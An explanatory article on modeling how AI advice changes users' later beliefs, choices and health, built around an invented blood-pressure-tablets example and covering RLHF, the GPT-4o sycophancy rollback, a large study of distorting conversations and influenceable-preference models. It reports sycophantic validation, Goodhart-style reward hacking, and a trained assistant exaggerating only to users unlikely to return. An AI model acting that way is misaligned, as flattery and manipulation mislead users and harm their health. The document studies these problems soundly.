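# Modeling how AI advice changes a user's later state and choices

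## Why a user's first reaction is a poor measure of advice

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are chatbots that run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous collections of it. People use them for writing, coding and looking things up, and also for advice on questions such as whether to leave a job, how to answer a former partner, or whether to keep taking a medicine. Most of the good or harm from such advice comes after the conversation, through what the person does next. Modeling the effects of AI advice means describing what happens afterward in terms that someone can measure or simulate, estimating how different replies would change it, and using the estimates to test and train assistants.

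Companies that build assistants mostly record *immediate feedback*, a rating or choice that a person gives right after a reply, before it has had any further effect. The *downstream outcome* is what happens to the user later as a result of what they did with the advice. Immediate feedback carries some information about downstream outcomes, since a confusing or plainly wrong reply tends to annoy people and serve them badly. But it can mislead when a reply is pleasant to read and bad to act on.

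### From reply to outcome

A reply changes what the user believes. That belief influences a decision, which, together with a good deal of luck, produces an outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) models this as two phases. The user first talks with the assistant and then acts, and the acting phase lasts long enough for results to arrive. The user cares about how the acting phase goes.

A rating at the end of the chat falls exactly between the phases. The user has a new belief and no results, so the rating can only be a forecast of how things will turn out, and the assistant has just shaped the belief behind the forecast. That leaves an assistant two routes to a high rating: advice that leads to good results, or advice that makes the user expect good results. Liang and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops measuring well once people optimize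 for it. When they trained a shopping assistant on immediate ratings from simulated customers, satisfaction climbed while the real value of the customers' choices fell. (Their remedy is hindsight feedback, a rating given after the rater has seen a real or simulated outcome.)

Suppose a person's tablets for high blood pressure make them dizzy, and they ask an assistant whether to stop taking them. Reply A says that taking a break is reasonable. Reply B says to call a pharmacist or doctor today before changing anything. In this invented example, users give A an average satisfaction of 0.90 and B 0.70, on a scale from 0 to 1. Half of the users who get A stop the tablets, compared with one in ten of those who get B. Ninety days later, blood pressure is controlled in 80% of those who continue and 40% of those who stop.

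The chance of controlled blood pressure after each reply is an average over the two things the user might do:

- Reply A: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.60
- Reply B: 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.76

| | Reply A: a break is reasonable | Reply B: call first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at the end of the chat | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Chance of stopping the tablets | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Chance of controlled blood pressure at 90 days | 0.60 | 0.76 |

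Ranking the two replies by blood pressure therefore reverses their ranking by satisfaction. The gap in blood pressure outcomes, 0.16, is the reply's effect on stopping (0.40) multiplied by the effect of stopping on blood pressure (also 0.40). If either effect were zero, the two replies would tie on blood pressure, and satisfaction would be a sensible way to choose between them. This is roughly the case for a request for a birthday poem, where what the user does next matters very little.

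The calculation also assumes that continuing and stopping have the same effects whichever reply came first, and that 0.80 and 0.40 are effects of the choice itself. These assumptions may not hold in real data. Users who follow reply B and see a pharmacist may have their prescription changed, and the people who stop may already have been doing worse.

Comparing 0.60 with 0.76 is a *counterfactual comparison* between what happens to people who get reply A and what would have happened to the same people, at the same moment, had they got reply B. Nobody observes both outcomes for one person, and a single person's story can mislead badly. Suppose 1,000 users get reply A. Five hundred stop their tablets, and 200 of those still have controlled blood pressure at day 90. Each of the 200 has good reason to think the advice was sound. Yet 160 more of the 1,000 would have had controlled blood pressure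 after reply B, and none of them can tell that they belong to that group.

Users will therefore have difficulty correcting the problem by learning whom to trust. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants who were shown the right answers adjusted their reliance on an assistant to its accuracy over a few rounds. Users who get financial, dietary or career advice aren't shown the right answers. Results come late and depend on so many other things that it is hard to tell whether the assistant's advice caused a failure.

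Advice can also do harm by changing what the user bothers to find out before deciding. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a rational person who hears advice, updates their belief, and then decides how much further checking is worth the effort. Informative advice can leave this person with a worse final choice than no advice would have, because the shift in belief can make checking look unnecessary even when the advice isn't accurate enough to replace it. In the tablets case, reply A may do harm by making the phone call to the pharmacist seem pointless. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens with real users, but it is a reason to record whether people checked as well as what they chose.

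### How training turns ratings into behavior

What ratings miss matters more because developers use them to train models as well as to monitor them. After its initial training on text, a language model just continues whatever it is given. Developers first train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several responses to a prompt, some signal scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score, which training is meant to increase, is called the *reward*. An assistant's *policy* is the rule by which it picks its reply, which here is the trained model itself.

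People cannot score every response in a training run, so developers commonly have them compare pairs of responses, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people prefer. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), OpenAI collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, then optimized the assistant against the resulting reward model on about 31,000 prompts.

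Language models can do the rating too, but an AI judge that reads only the conversation has the same information as the human it replaces, and its ratings also reflect the habits of whoever wrote its instructions. In an experiment with automated judges, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that scoring guidelines that describe supportiveness as validation or deference can make the trained model more agreeable. Extreme agreeableness is called sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines as endorsing a user's false belief when the prompt signals that belief.

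Reinforcement learning did not have to be this short-sighted. In its general form it is a theory of long-run consequences, and Lambert explains it with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room. The policy decides whether to switch the heater on, the room warms or cools in response, and the thermostat earns a reward of 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target. What it tries to maximize is a sum over time,

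r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The *horizon* is how far ahead the sum runs.

In the tablets example, the *user state* is the set of facts about the person that shape their next choice: what they believe about the medicine, how much they trust the assistant, whether they take the tablets out of habit, and their current blood pressure. The assistant's replies and the user's own actions both change this state, and a 90-day horizon would include the outcome.

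Standard training on human ratings ignores most of this. Prompts come from a fixed dataset, and the reply to one has no influence on the next. As a result, Lambert writes, there are no state transitions, the reward applies to the response as a whole, and the horizon is usually a single step. The sum then reduces to its first term, r₀, which is a predicted rating, so training compares A and B only by their ratings of 0.90 and 0.70. Developers can extend the horizon over a conversation of several turns, but it still ends about 90 days too early.

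Developers no longer train models on ratings alone. They also reward mathematical answers and program code that a computer can check immediately, so for those tasks the outcome is available during training. No computer can check the answer to a question like "Should I stop taking my tablets?" in the same way.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to GPT-4o shows what extra weight on immediate feedback can do. OpenAI rolled it out on 24 and 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted screenshots of extravagant praise. CNN (2025) reported that one user told the chatbot about stopping their medication and undergoing a spiritual awakening, and it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken writes in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on that case when the BBC asked. OpenAI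 changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began a full return to the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's fullest explanation of its sycophantic update is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes involving memory and fresher data. Another was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback, which can favor agreeable answers, probably amplified the shift.

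The tests before launch had the same gap as the training. OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The small share of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. A few expert testers reported that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluation and A/B results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

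The episode shows that a large developer can train and test a model partly on immediate approval, get good results on both, and still withdraw the model within days. OpenAI called its account an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so the share of blame that falls on user ratings is unknown. No one published figures on what users went on to do, either. The screenshots show what the model wrote, but outsiders can't tell whether the person in the medication case had really stopped taking anything.

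OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, admitted that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. That is an improvement, but it may not help the person with the tablets, because high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms. Someone who stops the medicine is no longer dizzy, feels better, and might well still be pleased with reply A at day 90.

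### A million and a half conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a broader picture than the GPT-4o story, which covers one bad week at one company. The study analyzed 1,499,397 consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave a person with false beliefs (reality distortion), with value judgments that are not really their own (value judgment distortion), or with actions that do not fit their values (action distortion).

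Models read the conversations to protect privacy. A small Claude model discarded those with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding, and kept 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded each remaining conversation from none to severe for each kind of distortion. On a test set of 350 gradings from 50 conversations, its grades matched a human labeler's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. This is accurate enough to estimate rough frequencies, but gives less confidence in the distinction between moderate and severe distortion.

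Severe cases were rare, at about 1 conversation in 1,300 for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions, according to Anthropic. Mild cases were far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Roughly 5% of conversations about health and wellness reached at least the moderate level on some measure.

The threshold for "severe" is also high. In one example from the grading instructions, which resembles the tablets case, a user believes that common antidepressants cause permanent brain damage and wants to quit abruptly, and the assistant partly agrees. The instructions class that as mild, so a reply like A could easily be missing from the headline rates.

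Sharma and colleagues took the ratings from a separate set of 563,612 conversations, from October 2024 to November 2025, in which users had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Overall, 79.8% of the clicks were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, that share was higher in conversations with moderate or severe potential for it.

Some transcripts showed signs that the harm had actually happened. In the December sample, 0.048% of conversations showed a user adopting a distorted belief, and 0.018% showed a user acting on the assistant's guidance and regretting it. In a typical regret case, the user sent a romantic interest or a relative a message that Claude had drafted, then came back and said something like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Among rated conversations, those with signs of regretted action scored below the baseline. The reversal from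 the tablets example therefore also appears in real use, but the grading method partly explains it. Graders counted a case only if the user expressed regret, and people who express regret seldom click thumbs-up.

More troublingly, users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief continued to rate their conversations above the baseline. Some of them had ended relationships or confronted people because of that belief. If advice has distorted the belief a person uses to judge it, asking them again later will not help much unless events have since contradicted that belief.

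A carefully built reward model, however, need not have the full bias of raw thumbs data. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model of the kind used to train assistants, meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used it to choose the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, which were designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. The chosen replies were about as prone to this as replies taken at random, so the reward model did not correct the bias either.

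All of this evidence comes from transcripts of single conversations with one company's product. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. They could confirm actual harm only when a user reported it later in the same conversation, so they consider their rates of actual harm probably a lower bound. Users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply to the same question. If a user got reply A, clicked thumbs-up and stopped the tablets that evening, the dataset would show only a satisfied user who had asked about dizziness. Finding out how that user was doing at day 90 would require a trial that follows people up after the conversation.

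## Choosing which later outcome to count

Anyone following up with people after a conversation first has to decide which outcome to measure. This choice needs as much care as the follow-up itself, because two reasonable outcomes can rank the same pair of replies in opposite orders. For advice about health, money or relationships, there are five main outcomes to consider.

| Outcome | What it captures | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
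|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical or financial result | A change in health or money that others can verify | Weeks to years | It leaves out other things the person cares about |
| Self-reported well-being | How life is going by the person's own account | Days to months | People's standards shift between reports |
| Later regret | Whether the person would choose the same again | After results arrive, and it can keep changing | Luck affects it as well as the quality of the advice |
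| Accuracy of beliefs | Whether the advice left the person better informed | The same day | Well-informed people can still act badly |
| Continued use of the product | Whether the person came back | Days | Habit and unsolved problems also bring people back |

A blood pressure reading doesn't depend on what the person thinks of the assistant, but it reflects only one part of their health. An assistant could raise the share of users with controlled blood pressure by frightening people into taking tablets that make them faint.

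Self-reported well-being covers more of life, but people may change how they judge it between one report and the next. Health researchers call this *response shift*. *Pooling Time Series Based on Slightly Different Questions About the Same Topic* gives the example of a person who rated their chronic pain at about 7 out of 10, then rated the same pain at 5 after the worse pain of a kidney stone. This is recalibration, a change in the person's internal scale. People can also change how much each part of life matters to them, or what they think well-being includes.

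*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies that had looked for such shifts, of which 130 had found at least one. The typical recalibration was modest, mostly between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, but the effect of a chatbot's advice on well-being could easily be that small too. A randomized comparison cancels out shifts that happen equally in both groups, but not those caused by the advice itself. Researchers can look for a shift with a *then-test*, in which people at follow-up rate their starting condition again. A gap between the new rating and the original suggests recalibration, though it could also come from poor memory.

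Measured regret depends partly on luck and timing, although regret sounds closer to what an adviser should care about. *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors* reports that the standard questionnaire, the Decision Regret Scale, focuses more on the option and its outcome than on how the person decided. Someone who stops the tablets and stays well by luck will therefore regret nothing. *Decision regret of cancer patients after radiotherapy* cites a large study of prostate cancer in which regret became more common over time among patients who had radiotherapy and less common among those whose doctors only monitored the disease. An early survey and a late one could therefore rank those two choices differently.

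Beliefs can be measured much sooner. If a user who got reply A thinks they have a 90% chance of controlled blood pressure without the tablets, when the illustrative figure is 40%, an evaluator can find that out the same evening. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes, as a minimum, that an assistant should not, on average, increase the error in factual beliefs that shape what a person wants. The rule covers only facts, since moral disagreements have no agreed answer to check against.

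Continued use is the easiest outcome to collect but the hardest to interpret, because a person whose pharmacist has fixed the problem has no reason to ask the AI again.

### How far ahead, and compared with what

Someone who stops the tablets may feel better within days, have uncontrolled blood pressure at day 90, and have a stroke years later. Stopping would look like a success over a one-week horizon. A ten-year horizon would include the strokes, but a developer would have to wait ten years for the result and would lose track of many users.

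The discount factor γ can shorten the horizon without anyone noticing. A common rule of thumb treats 1/(1 − γ) as the effective horizon. With one step per day, γ = 0.9 gives a horizon of ten days, and a result on day 90 gets a weight of 0.9⁹⁰, or about 0.00008. With γ = 0.99, the weight is about 0.40. A designer who picks 0.9 because it looks close to 1 will in practice ignore blood pressure. Setting γ to match people's own impatience is no safer. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often plan to wait for a larger benefit and then take the immediate one as the moment approaches.

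The outcome also has to be compared with what would have happened with no advice. In the tablets example, the chance of control is 0.16 higher with reply B than with reply A, but that difference doesn't show how much good or harm either reply does. If half of users would have stopped the tablets anyway, reply A changes nothing and reply B raises the chance of control by 0.16. If only one in ten would have stopped, reply A lowers the chance by 0.16 and reply B changes nothing. Users' condition before the chat is not a substitute for this comparison, because some dizziness passes without any advice.

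Deciding whether an assistant should answer such questions at all therefore requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the assistant. That baseline is hard to define, since the person might have called a pharmacist or asked another chatbot. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For an educational assistant, it might be a human tutor.

### When advice changes the standard

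The advice may also change what the person wants. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The shift also appeared among people who had first wanted a human. In a 28-day trial with 981 participants, run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences away from humans and toward AI, but only when the conversations were personal.

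The shift may be reasonable, because participants found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and some may have learned something true. But a company that counted their return as proof of good advice would partly be counting the first conversation's effect on their preferences.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a mathematical form. The usual model behind reinforcement learning, called a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function R. Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything about the person that affects how they evaluate events, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next step follows

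T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which is the probability of a new situation s′ and a new standard θ′, given the old ones and the assistant's action. Each standard has its own reward function, R_θ, so one event can get different scores depending on which version of the person judges it. The model is called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP.

Adding up rewards over a horizon of H steps now requires a choice of judge:

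- Initial standard: the sum of R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Standard at each moment: the sum of R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)
- Final standard: the sum of R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

In one example, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially scores each exposure at −100, but the first one converts him, and he scores every later one at +100. Doing nothing scores zero. If the system scores each step by Bob's standard at that moment, repeated exposure totals zero over two steps and beats doing nothing over three or more. If it scores every step by his final standard, exposure beats doing nothing even over one step. Using his initial standard protects him only if the system learned that standard before he was converted. If it first learned his standard afterward, it would work to keep him converted.

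Sticking to the initial standard can also make people miserable. Another of their characters, Derek, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would keep encouraging him to become one.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight such objectives. Each either rewarded some undesirable influence or was so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable policy. They also note that the same numbers can describe a different situation in which the influence looks welcome, so we can't tell from the mathematics alone which standard should be used.

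The tablets example can show the disagreement if we add more invented numbers. Suppose the person could keep taking the tablets, have a pharmacist arrange a lower dose, or stop. These options score 8, 7 and 4 out of ten for blood pressure control, and 2, 7 and 9 for freedom from dizziness. (The 8 and the 4 match the 80% and 40% used earlier.) Before the conversation, the person gives blood pressure a weight of 0.9 and dizziness 0.1. Accurate information about the danger of falls would raise the weight on dizziness to 0.5. Weeks of false reassurance that high blood pressure is harmless in anyone who feels well would raise it to 0.9.

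| Whose standard | Keep taking | Lower dose | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | **7.4** | 7.0 | 4.5 |
| After accurate information | 5.0 | **7.0** | 6.5 |
| After false reassurance | 2.6 | 7.0 | **8.5** |

The person's earlier preferences favor keeping the tablets, but their later preferences depend on what the assistant did in the meantime. If outcomes are scored by whichever standard the person ends up with, the assistant gets its highest score, 8.5, by falsely reassuring them and letting them stop the tablets. Leaving their standard alone and keeping the tablets scores 7.4, and informing them and lowering the dose scores 7.0. A third rule accepts a change of standard only if the person would endorse it. If they would endorse the change that came from accurate information but not the one that came from false reassurance, lowering the dose is the best choice under this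 rule.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter test, which allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every standard the person could end up holding. If inaction means keeping the tablets, the lower dose fails, because 7.4 is better than 7.0 by the original standard. Kanwal and Tran object that such a test would often lead to doing nothing in real situations.

Endorsement fits common sense best, and companies already appeal to it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, accepts reliance on Claude that a person "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. But it is hard to decide when to ask for a person's endorsement. People asked beforehand may refuse changes they would later be glad of, as in therapy, while the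 falsely reassured person will happily endorse the reassurance if asked afterward.

Kanwal and Tran measure reflective endorsement from the person's final point of view, so their measure alone would count the false reassurance as acceptable. They combine it with other limits, including the rule about factual beliefs and a cap on how far and how fast a person's preferences may move from where they would have gone under a baseline policy. The belief rule would prohibit the reassurance in the tablets example because it was false, but it would not prevent an assistant from changing someone's priorities by repeating true but one-sided points.

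Deliberation may help separate good changes from bad ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers ignoring some changed answers when the aim is to follow preferences people formed after weighing all the information. But Kanwal and Tran concede that someone still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

### Why watching people's choices doesn't settle it

Developers can't always tell which later outcome to count by observing what people choose, even when people's true interests stay fixed. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) shows why, using a model in which a deliberate part of the mind decides whether to engage with an item and an impulsive part determines for how long. Item *a* is more tempting and item *b* is worth more to the user, while the algorithm is designed to maximize engagement. A therapy chatbot's validating mode could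 be an example of *a*, with longer conversations and slower progress.

The user can push the algorithm toward *b* by refusing *a*, but each refusal gives up the smaller benefit of *a*. When other users' tastes push the algorithm strongly toward *a*, refusing is worthwhile only if

1/(1 − γ) > r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r is the true value of each item and γ is now the user's own discount factor. If *b* is worth 10 and *a* is worth 8, the user must look more than five interactions ahead. If *a* is worth 9, the figure is ten. A user who looks less far ahead accepts *a* every time, exactly like someone who really prefers it, so a record of which items each user accepted cannot tell the two apart.

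A signal that takes a little effort helps, such as an extra click to show disinterest. If *a* holds people twice as long as *b* and the effort of the click is set at 1, the required horizon in the first case falls from 5 to 3.5. These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them. Someone asking about tablets often doesn't, so their choices may reveal even less.

### Well-being as a training target

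Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that every provider of language models should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode trained directly for long-term well-being. They define well-being as how far an interaction supports a person's functioning and life outcomes over time, beyond improving their mood. Ordinary preference training could remain the default for work such as coding and summarizing.

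Anderson and colleagues argue mainly that people bring assistants problems for which a good adviser must sometimes say unwelcome things. For example, a user may keep asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but repeating it over several weeks can delay the user from looking at the situation honestly, and ratings of single replies will not penalize the repetition. They propose following up days or weeks later with users who agree to it, first to evaluate models and then, if the measures prove valid, to train them. The follow-ups could combine outcomes specific to the decision with established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and the PERMA Profiler, which measures several components of flourishing.

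The obvious objection is that an assistant trained to improve people's lives may become paternalistic and start overruling what they want. It also talks to far more people than any one person could. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist a person's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term flourishing, and whether individuals, communities, companies or democratic institutions should get to define flourishing.

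Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode and the assistant's role in it. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The assistant should briefly explain any pushback in terms of the user's goals or the evidence, and the user can always overrule the assistant. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) reaches a similar position by treating the assistant as a fiduciary, an adviser who has a duty to act in the client's interests but leaves decisions to the client.

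Letting users overrule advice protects them from coercion better than from steering. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can still push people, and they want auditors to examine those too. An assistant could also learn in training which exaggerations make people decide "correctly", even if it formally leaves every decision to them. The right to overrule advice protects people much less when the advice has misinformed them.

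The second objection is that people disagree about what well-being is. Some philosophers identify it with pleasure, others with living virtuously or developing one's abilities. Anderson and colleagues don't choose a definition, and say they need only the weaker claim that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide. That claim justifies measuring more than ratings, but it isn't enough to train a model, because training needs a reward and somebody has to decide how much a gain in comfort counts against a loss in health. They recommend keeping the goals separate and making the trade-offs explicit, which at least lets outsiders see and dispute the weights.

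Both objections are weaker when the user has a definite goal and others can verify the result. Most people who take blood pressure tablets, for example, want controlled blood pressure. It is much less clear what an assistant should try to achieve for someone who asks whether to leave a marriage, and a general well-being score could hide many value judgments in that case.

### A specification for the tablets example

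For the person with dizziness, a specific health outcome is easier to defend than a general score. An evaluator could write down the following before collecting any data.

| | Choice |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Controlled blood pressure, from a cuff reading |
| Horizon | 90 days, with no discounting within that period |
| Comparison | Reply B against reply A for similar users, and each against no assistant |
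| Subgroups | People with previous falls, people who cannot easily reach a pharmacist or doctor, and people who had already decided to stop |
| Must not worsen | Falls and fainting, accuracy of beliefs about stopping, and contact with pharmacists and doctors |

The subgroups matter because "call a pharmacist today" may be useless advice for some people, which reply B's average of 0.76 would not show. Dizziness should be reported separately because more users continue the tablets after reply B, so more of them may stay dizzy. A strict rule against any increase in dizziness would exclude B even if it prevented much more serious harm.

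Some people will understand the risks and still stop because they would rather not be dizzy. They count as failures under the main outcome if their blood pressure rises. An evaluator who also records what people believed when they stopped can report these users separately from those who stopped because they thought stopping was safe.

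## Representing the user as someone who changes

A blood pressure reading at day 90 shows a person's condition at that point, but not what led to it. They may have stopped taking their tablets because the advice misled them, because they no longer believed the assistant, or because the pharmacy had run out. A developer would respond differently to each cause. To distinguish between them, the developer needs a *user dynamics model*, which describes how the user state changes after a reply and after the user's own actions.

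### From a reply to a new state

The user state has a mental part and a physical part. Let z stand for the person's beliefs, trust and habits, and w for their body and circumstances, such as their blood pressure and how many tablets they have left. If a is the assistant's reply and t counts the rounds, each round has four steps:

1. The user observes something: oₜ ~ P(o | wₜ, aₜ)
2. Their mind changes: zₜ ~ P(z | zₜ₋₁, oₜ)
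3. They act: uₜ ~ P(u | zₜ, wₜ)
4. The world responds: wₜ₊₁ ~ P(w | wₜ, uₜ)

The sign ~ means "comes at random from", and P(o | wₜ, aₜ) is the probability of each possible observation o, given the user's circumstances and the reply. The other lines read the same way. The observation oₜ is everything the user notices, including the reply and how they feel. The action uₜ is what they then do, such as taking the tablets, stopping them or calling a pharmacist.

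Suppose the dizzy person gets reply A. They read that a break is reasonable, come to believe that stopping is safe, and stop. Over the next days the dizziness fades and their blood pressure rises. In the next round they notice that they are less dizzy but not that their blood pressure is higher, because they can't feel it. Everything they notice supports stopping, so their belief grows stronger even if the assistant says nothing more. A home blood pressure cuff would change only step 1, but it could break this loop.

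The reply aₜ appears only in step 1, so in this model advice affects blood pressure only through what the person reads, thinks and does. That is reasonable for an assistant that only talks. An agent that can reorder tablets or message a clinic also acts on the world directly, so aₜ would have to appear in step 4 as well.

Chaining the steps gives a single rule, P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), where sₜ is the whole user state just before the reply. Carroll and colleagues' transition rule has the same form, but writing out the steps separately makes the user's action explicit, which is useful because an evaluator can check whether someone stopped taking their tablets much more easily than what they were thinking.

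For the tablets example, a reasonable state would contain six variables.

| Variable | Why the model needs it | How fast it changes | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizziness | It gives the person a reason to stop | Hours to days | Ask the person |
| Belief about the drug | It drives the decision to continue or stop | Minutes, after a reply | Ask how likely their blood pressure is to stay controlled without tablets |
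| Trust in the assistant | It sets how far a reply moves the belief | Over several conversations, or suddenly after a bad one | See whether they followed earlier advice |
| Habit | Someone with a firm habit takes the tablet without deciding afresh each morning | Weeks | Count tablets over a month |
| Supply | Nobody can take a tablet they don't have | Daily, with a jump at each refill | Check pharmacy records |
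| Blood pressure | It is the main outcome | Days to weeks | Take a cuff reading |

A variable belongs in the state if it would improve the forecast of the person's next action or health when all the other variables are already known. Leaving one out can lead the model to attribute an effect to the wrong cause. If a shortage empties the pharmacies in the week that a developer releases a new version of the AI, a model that omits drug supply will attribute the rise in people stopping their medication to the new version's advice. But every added variable needs data, and few follow-up studies could support a long list.

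### Two episodes instead of one

Trust belongs in the table only if users come back. Suppose a third reply, C, greatly exaggerates the danger of missing a tablet, and only 2% of users stop, compared with 10% after reply B. The chance of controlled blood pressure after C is 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.792, which is better than B's 0.76.

Some months later the same users have the same problem again. By then half of those who got C have lost trust in the assistant, compared with 5% of those who got B. People without trust stop with chance 0.50 whatever the assistant tells them, so 60% of them have controlled blood pressure. If the assistant gives the same reply as before, the second episode goes as follows:

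- Reply B: 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.752
- Reply C: 0.50 × 0.792 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.696

| Chance of controlled blood pressure | Reply B both times | Reply C both times |
|---|---|---|
| First episode | 0.760 | 0.792 |
| Second episode | 0.752 | 0.696 |
| Average | 0.756 | 0.744 |

A test that ended after one episode would pick C, and a test over two episodes would pick B. (These numbers are as invented as the earlier ones, and they assume that trust is the only thing that carries over.)

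The result depends on how many people lose trust and how much the second episode is discounted. C would also come out ahead over two episodes if fewer than 37.5% of its users lost trust. Because C gains 0.032 in the first episode and loses 0.056 in the second, it is ahead too if the second episode has less than about 0.57 times the weight of the first.

An assistant that could choose freely would give B first and C second, which is worse behavior than either fixed choice. The two episodes yield 0.760 and 0.95 × 0.792 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.782, for an average of 0.771. This is higher than the average for either fixed choice because nothing after the second episode counts, so losing the user's trust then doesn't lower the score. Real users have no agreed last episode, but a system trained this way could learn to exaggerate only to people who seem unlikely to return. Modeling trust therefore gives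 an assistant a reason to be honest only when dishonesty would lower its later scores. The specification for the tablets example also needs its separate rule that beliefs about stopping must not become less accurate.

### What the assistant cannot see

The assistant never observes trust directly. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Know You Before You Speak*, give the example of a user who writes, "I've been taking the new medication for two weeks". The user could be worried about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of giving up, and a good reply would differ in each case.

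The standard model for this situation is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, in which the decision-maker sees only clues to the state. Liang and colleagues' hindsight training uses the same formalism. The assistant keeps a probability b for each possible state and revises it after every message:

bₜ(s) ∝ P(message | s) × Σ P(s | s′, aₜ₋₁) bₜ₋₁(s′)

The sum over all earlier states s′ is the forecast of the current state given the assistant's last reply. The first factor is the probability that someone in state s would write this message. The ∝ sign means the results still need rescaling to add up to 1.

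Suppose that 60% of users who have lost trust write curtly when they return, compared with 30% of those who still trust the assistant. After reply C, the forecast was a 50% chance of lost trust, and a curt message raises it to 67%. After reply B, the forecast was 5%, and the same message raises it to only about 10%. To interpret a message correctly, the assistant has to take into account what it told the user last time.

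### Why slow changes are hard to learn

In the example, trust collapses after a single reply. In real use it may drift so slowly that no single reply has a visible effect. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*, show why this kind of drift can defeat reinforcement learning. They use a deliberately simple model of a recommender system, the software that picks a person's videos, songs or news. It can offer "Choc", which is tempting but lowers the user's satisfaction over time, or "Kale", which is less tempting but raises it. A running total p keeps track of past items:

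pₜ₊₁ = βpₜ + 1 after Kale, or βpₜ − 1 after Choc

The number β is below 1, so old items gradually stop counting. Satisfaction s is an S-shaped function of the total,

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

where τ sets how sharply satisfaction responds. The user's engagement with an item is s times the item's appeal, plus random noise. The system sees the engagement but never s or p.

In one experiment, β was 0.9, τ was 0.25, and the appeal was 8 for Choc and 2 for Kale. When a user starts with a satisfaction of 0.5, their average engagement is 4 with Choc and 1 with Kale. If the user gets only Choc, satisfaction eventually falls to about 0.08 and engagement to 0.6. If they get only Kale, satisfaction rises to 0.92 and engagement to 1.8. Kale therefore produces three times as much engagement as Choc in the long run, even though Choc produces four times as much at the first step.

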